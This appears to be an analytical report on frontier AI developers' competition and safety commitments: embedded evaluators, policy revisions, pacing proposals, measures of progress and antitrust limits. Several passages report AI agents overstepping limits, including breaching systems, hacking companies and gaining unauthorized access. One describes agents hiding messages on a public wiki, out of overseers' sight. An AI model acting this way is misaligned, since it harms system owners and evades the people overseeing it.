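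OpenAI followed on November 16, introducing four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for two of them.

| Company | Evaluator | Size or length | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | The company's risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up its research |
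| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior |
| OpenAI | METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the systems that monitor models |
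| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not stated | What happens inside models during training |

Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's program fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. When employees contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. This rule could discourage the employees most worried about a problem from raising it.

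OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such programs and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

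Mowshowitz welcomed the program because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, and he thought all four organizations were good choices. But Goodfire's role looked to him much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

At Anthropic, the main difficulty has been publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could at least disclose the removals and describe the gaps.

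That reason may be sincere, since details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But withholding them means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the question they most need to check. Competition therefore limits one of the main precautions against its own dangers. A government inspector with access to several companies could compare their evidence without publishing it, though inspectors can leak secrets too.

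Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of one developer copying another's caution, because Altman's public promise came within days of Amodei's. How much competition contributed is less clear. OpenAI had just had a serious accident and faced questions from the public and the White House, so it might have invited outsiders in anyway. Anthropic's promise probably affected how soon OpenAI acted and how much it promised, but the access OpenAI offered two months later was much narrower. Companies will tend to match a rival's promise and then offer narrower access if recruits and reporters notice promises more than the terms of access.

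### Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Developers have also accounted for their rivals' behavior in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase overall danger. Google DeepMind warned in its framework that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous release by a rival could reduce the precautions Meta's own model needed.

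Anthropic kept a similar option from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Anthropic insider's personal account, says every earlier version of the company's policy included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

These clauses make some sense when the risk is deliberate misuse. If criminals can already download a rival's unprotected model that is just as good, strict safeguards on a second model may inconvenience honest customers and prevent little crime. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a second badly controlled system adds its own chance of an accident even if another company already has one.

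Such clauses could also trigger one another. If three companies each promise to be careful only as long as the others are, one careless release could free all three from their promises. OpenAI's condition about overall danger offers some protection, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would previously have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The new policy replaced that automatic stop with more flexible responses. Under the new condition, quoted by Axios, Anthropic would delay a potentially catastrophic model as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

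The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly. Leads at the frontier are usually brief, so the condition may rarely apply. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use for safety when it needs that time most.

Competition was one cause of the revision. An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Politics also contributed, because no law would have made those competitors stop at the same threshold. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators acted.

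Anthropic also had reasons to change its policy that would apply without any rivals. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the new version that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings over more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the industry from the company's own safety roadmap, and provides for risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. Amodei later defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, and a company does need room to change its rules as it learns which tests are informative.

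The revision still made Anthropic's future conduct harder to predict. In an assurance game, a firm promise to stop can make restraint easier for everyone, but a promise that lapses when the race gets close offers little reassurance just when rivals are most worried. But rivals who had read the earlier versions closely would have known that Anthropic could change its mind.

Frequent changes also make it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its policy, though better knowledge may justify each change. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, was still current on December 2, and it includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed new thresholds for two of the most serious dangers, automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons.

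### Shorter tests and late safety reports

Some of the strongest evidence that companies cut corners comes from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for serious risks. OpenAI had given testers of GPT-4, which it released in 2023, about six months. One of those testers said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. People familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release models quickly.

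OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that their GPT-5 tests covered long-term autonomy, deception, laboratory work and hacking. A company can widen the range of tests while allowing less time for each. Companies also release models more often than they did in 2023, and a tester who knows the last version needs less time to check a small update. But automated tests mostly find problems their designers anticipated, so a few days may not be enough to discover a new kind of danger.

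Safety reports also came late or not at all. In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report in August.

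A race gives companies a reason to release models first and write the safety reports later. Cost is unlikely to explain the delays, because a report is cheap compared with training a model. However, Anthropic was in the same race and usually published its reports with its models. Competition can therefore explain why every company was tempted to release early, but whether a company did so must have depended on its managers' choices. California's SB 53 has since reduced that temptation by requiring large developers, from January 2026, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

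### The Pentagon dispute

In a dispute in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reported that the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks.

OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, so it may have thought its agreement contained adequate limits. Critics say the agreement allows broad military use, including surveillance of US citizens. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October.

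Politics caused the dispute, since the government was punishing Anthropic for the conditions it set as a supplier. Competition let the government do this with little loss to itself. If Anthropic had been the only company with a suitable model, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms or do without. Having several suppliers to choose from protects ordinary customers from an abusive company, but here it also let the Pentagon avoid a cautious company's terms.

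A refusal of this kind works only if every capable supplier refuses. If each of four suppliers independently had a 70% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only 24% of the time. Other precautions depend less on unanimity. If three of four companies test their models thoroughly, the public still benefits from those tests.

Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. The public can evidently reward a company for taking a stand, as the race-to-the-top view predicts. But the prospect of that reward did not stop OpenAI from taking the contract, and a few days of downloads are weak evidence that customers will keep rewarding caution for years.

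### When companies have held back

Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety even without an agreement. In his reply to critics, Amodei cites Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, the model whose discovery of software flaws the company announced in April 2026. He also cites its strict filters against biological weapons, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, in ways the public couldn't see.

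OpenAI partly paused its work after the Hugging Face incident. The obvious cause was that the accident was its own, which gave it new evidence about its agents and a reputation to repair. The pause shows that a company can respond to such evidence in the middle of a race, but it came after the harm, so it is not an example of rivalry making a developer more careful in advance.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Releases bring in customers, so this was more expensive than publishing a framework or giving evaluators access.

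A changed view of the risk seems to be the best explanation. Amodei had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could misbehave. The race was still as intense as before, so companies can evidently hold back despite competition if they become worried enough.

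A pause in releases leaves much of the danger in place because Anthropic can still train and use new models internally, where Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks to arise. Amodei rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If the company keeps improving its models in private, pausing releases may protect the public from misuse without giving researchers much more time to learn how to control the models.

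### How good the best practices are

Even if every company copied the leader, they would be only as safe as the leader's practices. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, OpenAI rose from C to C+ between July and December 2025, Google DeepMind from C− to C, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai from F to D. Anthropic stayed at C+, and Meta and xAI stayed at D.

A race to the top would look roughly like this, with several followers improving toward the leader. The same pattern would also appear if the reviewers' criteria had changed or companies had become better at answering the reviewers' questions. In both editions, no company, including the leader, scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so its graders may be demanding, but companies' own safety claims need at least as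 much scrutiny.

By contrast, the average score in Stanford University's index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed the questions. In the 2025 round, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero for its description of how it acquired training data, as the description named only broad sources. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to hide such details, so competition probably discouraged openness here.

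In October 2026, METR reviewed a claim by Anthropic, the company with the best grade, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's analysis "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

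The following month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Safety that depends on a model's limited capability weakens as models become more capable. A company can be more careful than all its rivals, lead them to raise their standards, and still end up with inadequate safeguards if its own models improve faster than the safeguards do. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR find and publish these weaknesses, which customers and lawmakers could not have discovered on their own.

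### Whether a leader in safety also speeds up the race

The main objection to Anthropic's strategy is that to influence its rivals, a company has to build some of the most capable models, which pushes those rivals to move faster. Amodei accepts that this is a "real tension." He thinks a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but that its lead also speeds up the field.

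*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz summarizes, listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion in compute, its effort to design its own chips, and its heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. CA23 argues that Anthropic is racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and plans to pause only then, but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

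Whether the strategy reduces the overall danger depends on how much Anthropic's success speeds up dangerous AI and how much its example reduces the risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of disaster would be 20% without Anthropic, and each lost year of preparation adds three percentage points. If Anthropic's success brings dangerous AI forward by one year, the chance rises to 23%, and its example must cut that risk by about 13% to bring it back to 20%. If two years are lost, the chance rises to 26%, and the required cut is about 23%.

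Nobody knows how much Anthropic speeds up dangerous AI or how much it changes its rivals' safety practices. Its defenders can argue that its absence would delay dangerous AI very little, because several other companies are close behind. But they also need to show that it has a large effect on those companies' safety practices. A company influential enough to raise its rivals' standards probably also affects how fast they move, because they watch its products for both.

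People also disagree about how far ahead a company must be to compete on safety. Calvin criticized Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place," and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that better. Amodei has since written that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push for the lead. He also thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate. If so, getting other companies to copy them does little to make up for a faster race.

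Amodei's reply rests largely on Anthropic's record. He regards Calvin's complaints about compute, chips and research spending as criticisms of ordinary business that predates his call for pacing. He says the sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety over the past year far outweigh these criticisms, and that the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. This answers the charge of insincerity better than the charge of acceleration, because a company can make real sacrifices and still speed up its rivals.

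*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post by the AI-risk writer Nate Soares, argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make them race. By that standard, Anthropic's support for binding laws and its call for pacing count for more than its safer products, and its lobbying against stricter rules would count heavily against it. Calvin criticized a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In November, Amodei wrote that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed.

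He now partly accepts the objection. He still defends the race to the top, but thinks companies also need to slow down, under common limits that would require help from governments. Many people inside the companies share his doubt that setting an example will be enough. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers warned that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

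## The case for slowing down together

The employees who signed that statement wanted a way for all frontier developers to slow down at once. If a developer that is three months ahead stops for six months on its own, it ends up three months behind, loses customers and researchers, and barely makes the world safer, because its rivals keep going. If every developer stops for six months, the leader is still three months ahead and safety researchers have gained half a year. Amodei similarly argues for pacing, which he thinks could provide more time while letting developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead.

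A common limit has to be enforceable if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain by breaking it. In an assurance game, such as the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the limit mainly needs to make developers confident that their rivals will slow down too.

### From an employee statement to proposed laws

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. It aims to give society the option of buying time, but does not call for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

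John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A developer in an assurance game needs this kind of knowledge because it can't be reassured by a rival's worries if it doesn't know about them. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

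By September, several competing developers had disclosed accidents, which makes the problem hard to blame on one careless company. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, lists some of these accidents. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a secret message board and broken into a nonpublic Australian government health portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing, and Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

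In his first pacing essay, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

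Other leaders soon supported him, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). Karpf notes that Elon Musk also responded favorably. In July, the Google researcher Stephanie Chan had already named Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the leaders who publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

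In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the move a rare moment of agreement among the major labs but warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The White House was one of them. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

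In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei turned to legislation and proposed five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier developer would have to give them roughly the access an employee has.
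- **A speed limit:** developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier:** safety would have to keep up as models became more capable.

The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Developers already use AI for routine parts of this work, such as writing code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

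### What companies had promised and done by December

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two safety principles for the whole industry within hours of Amodei's second essay, according to 凤凰网's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026). Until a limit on everyone exists, a company gives up little by supporting it, so the company's promises and actions are more informative than its support.

| Company | Endorsed | Promised | Did |
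|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A law based on the five principles | To wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | Postponed its next large training run; gave METR access |
| OpenAI | Pacing, and two principles for the industry | Employee-like access for evaluators | Paused some training in the summer; gave evaluators narrower access |

According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The 14-day wait, which Anthropic describes as an experiment, is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first.

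OpenAI's pause came before Amodei's first essay, so it was not a response to his proposal. According to 凤凰网, the company discovered on July 20 that AI agents had breached its research systems. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and suspended reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards successful behavior) on its newest model for about two weeks. During that time, it strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring.

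These steps show that developers will accept short delays, at least after an accident or when they lose little by waiting. But by early December, no law or agreement required frontier developers to keep to a common pace.

### What a limit would measure

Before developers can agree on a limit, they have to agree on what to measure, such as how capable their models are, how fast their research is going or how much compute they use.

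On November 22, Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure of capability. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, testers look up the probability that the model gave to each correct piece of text, or token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token i. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct tokens, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

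Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, whereas scores on an ordinary test stop rising once models answer nearly every question correctly. Evaluators would need secret texts that no developer had trained on, and they would have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens. A more serious problem is that later training can make a model much better at hacking or carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the most dangerous improvements.

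The speed of research is closer to what worries Amodei, but it is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company's staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how much code they change. It also includes a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. These measures can diverge. For example, a company might run twice as many experiments but learn little more from them.

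METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how uncertain such estimates are. Its central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If a law required developers to slow down once progress doubled, Anthropic could argue that it was well below the limit and a regulator that it was far above. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

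Compute is easier to count, since chips and electricity are physical. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project compares Amodei's approach with the one he favors, which is to limit the compute that developers use for AI research. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers, because the same chips can do both. The limit would also have to fall over time to keep research at the same speed. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, the same chips would support three times as much research.

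Limiting one model may only shift computing power to others. In August, OpenAI saw early signs that its unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and confined it to more secure systems. Over the following week, OpenAI gave models of Astra's class 59.2% less computing power, but it gave other models 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that its total use fell by only about 2%. The restriction may have made Astra safer to study, but it probably did little to slow the company's research overall.

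In December, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing data on how fast their models were improving, but they still disagreed about the unit of measurement and the level at which to slow down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) and Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). Each company has a commercial reason to prefer a measure that makes its own models look less alarming. But the companies could start by reporting several measures for every model, then choose limits after seeing which measures best predicted dangerous behavior.

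### What would start and end a slowdown

Amodei's plan would let the government block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He favors doing this when a model reaches a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. The slowdown would end when the safeguards caught up.

This approach targets the actual danger, but someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models, but thinks disputes are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is weak. A developer would have better information than the regulator and a strong financial reason to argue that its model was safe.

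A waiting period requires less judgment. It starts when a developer finishes training a model and ends after a fixed number of days, unless an agency extends it. Evaluators inside the company could check its records to see which models its researchers were using. The wait would give them time to find problems before the model influenced its successors. But unless the agency extended the wait, it would end on schedule even if those problems hadn't been solved.

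Developers could also look for ways around such a rule. They often improve a model through many updates, each of which might be too small to count as a significant advance. They could also delay declaring a model finished while using early versions of it for research. A workable rule would have to cover these early versions and count small improvements together.

### How much time the waits would gain

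Lifland estimated how far the proposed waits would delay two milestones. His figures are the middle of a wide range of possible outcomes.

| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep making discoveries during those weeks and use them in the postponed training run.

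Waiting periods lose some of their effect for the same reason. Suppose a new model would make research k times as fast as the old one. During a wait of W days, researchers using the old model do as much as they could have done in W/k days with the new one. The wait therefore delays them by

W × (1 − 1/k) days.

If k is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days. Six such waits delay it by 28 days in total, and six 75-day waits delay it by 150. The delay grows with k, so a wait slows research more when the new model is a bigger improvement on the last.

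The mathematician Olle Häggström made a more generous calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that AI was six generations away from escaping human control and that all progress stopped during each 14-day wait. The six waits would then gain 84 days, which he considered hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic's measures gain very little time, but they could still be useful as practice if they show whether evaluators can enforce a wait and whether researchers learn anything during it.

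### The case for stopping altogether

Pacing lets models keep improving within limits, while a moratorium stops developers from building more capable ones. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow down, but in Häggström's analogy, a driver who has no idea where the edge is should stop the car.

People who favor a moratorium argue that nobody can set a safe speed without knowing which model will be the first to escape control. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, because he does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two. If he is right, a plan that gains a few months would mostly postpone the disaster.

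A complete stop may also be easier to check than a slower pace, because inspectors would look for any large training run without having to judge how capable a model was or whether its safeguards were adequate. Researchers could keep studying today's models, which Amodei calls an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. His remark supports a moratorium on new models as much as pacing, at least until researchers have learned most of what they can from current ones.

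Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He would resume it only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, and even then he would go as slowly as possible without losing the race. His proposal thus addresses the objection that a rival might exploit the pause.

Some advocates think one company should stop even if nobody follows, a strategy they call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Häggström bases it on the moral rule that people on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He says the blogger Scott Alexander opposes the strategy, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticized Alexander's arguments.

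The practical disagreement depends on how likely a careful company is to persuade governments to stop everyone by leaving the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 18% if the company stays and influences its rivals, 19% if it stops and nobody follows, and 10% if its decision persuades governments to stop everyone. Stopping is then better if it has more than about an 11% chance of persuading them. A dramatic announcement by a leading company might well persuade governments, or it might be forgotten after competitors hired the company's staff.

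Amodei rejects a halt partly because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small without one. Chips and new ideas would also accumulate during a long moratorium, so progress could be unusually fast when it ended, though ending it gradually would reduce this problem. The deepest disagreement is about whether a few extra months or years of careful work would be enough, and there is little evidence that they would.

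### Competition law

American competition law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If rivals agreed to hold back better products, a court might see them as a cartel, whatever their motives. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

Good intentions are a weak defense against antitrust charges. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Regulators also have reason to distrust agreements about technical progress. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

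Companies still have several legal options. Each can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did. Rivals may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. They may also be able to set joint safety standards, since courts tend to weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition.

The legally safest options are the least useful for reassuring a rival. Anthropic can decide alone to wait 14 days. An offer to wait 60 days if OpenAI does the same is closer to what competition law forbids, but it is the offer a developer in an assurance game would want to make. A law requiring everyone to wait would remove this problem. Congress could also protect a narrow safety agreement with public terms, a government supervisor and an end date. Until then, competition law is a good reason to avoid a private deal, but it does not stop a company from slowing down on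 its own.

### Whether a limit would protect the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. Andreessen argued in 2023 that executives who called for AI regulation stood to profit if the government shielded a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. A commenter quoted by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) accused Anthropic of seeking a bank-style federal charter and OpenAI of begging for a freeze before it ran out of money.

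Rules can favor large companies even if nobody intends them to. Suppose audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so it would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. A long freeze would also prevent a newcomer from overtaking the leaders with a better model.

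How much a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on how lawmakers write the rules. If a limit covers only the most capable models, a company far behind the frontier can keep improving without paying for an audit, and can even catch up while the leaders wait. Rules that require every developer to get a license, or that restrict open-weight models well below the frontier, would protect the leaders much more.

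Amodei would let states go further than federal rules, and he thinks that obeying AI regulations should not protect companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions, which seem odd for someone who only wants protection. They don't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, but a rule can benefit the public even if a company supports it partly for profit.

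### Investors and outsiders

Investors may punish a company that slows down, especially one that has promised to pay for enormous amounts of compute. Karpf points out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares. A common limit would reduce this pressure, because customers would have no faster rival to go to. But companies would still have to pay for the chips they had ordered in the expectation of rapid growth.

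Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay, to $98.85. Parekh reports that news coverage linked the rise to the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to be very costly. They may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, or that regulation would protect the company's position. Their reaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to a year's delay.

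Companies that do not join an agreement are a harder problem. Suppose every member stopped while the Chinese developer of the best open-weight model continued at full speed. That developer is three months behind the members and would catch up in about three months, or about six if half of its progress came from copying them. Slowing down instead of stopping would give outsiders less opportunity to catch up, but it would also gain less time.

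American companies could therefore agree to use their lead for a short delay. The delay of many years that Lifland wants would almost certainly require China's participation. Amodei's third step includes proposals for China, among them a limit on recursive self-improvement and an option for both countries to pause if the risks became too high. LawAI argues that any practical plan for pacing needs a policy on China, since the danger could otherwise come from Chinese models.

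### Whether companies lobby for what they say they want

While Anthropic's chief executive was calling for restraint, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on November 5 that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as the year before. Critics can reasonably call this hypocritical, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also race while sincerely asking for a rule that made everyone stop.

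Lobbying is a better test of sincerity, because a company can support a strict law without losing ground to rivals before it takes effect. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it supported SB 53 but drafted the federal bill that Calvin criticized. In his second essay, Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models even inside the companies that built them. A voluntary accord can't give the government that power, so the bills that Anthropic and OpenAI support in Congress will be better evidence of what they want than their essays.

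## What experiments and races in other fields show

Companies' statements about racing are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know what rewards and risks the companies expect. In an experiment, researchers can set the rewards and risks themselves and watch what people do. Finished races in other fields are less controlled than experiments, but they had real stakes and their outcomes are known.

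### A race game with cash prizes

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of strangers play rival companies in an online technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

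Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds therefore faced a 20% risk.

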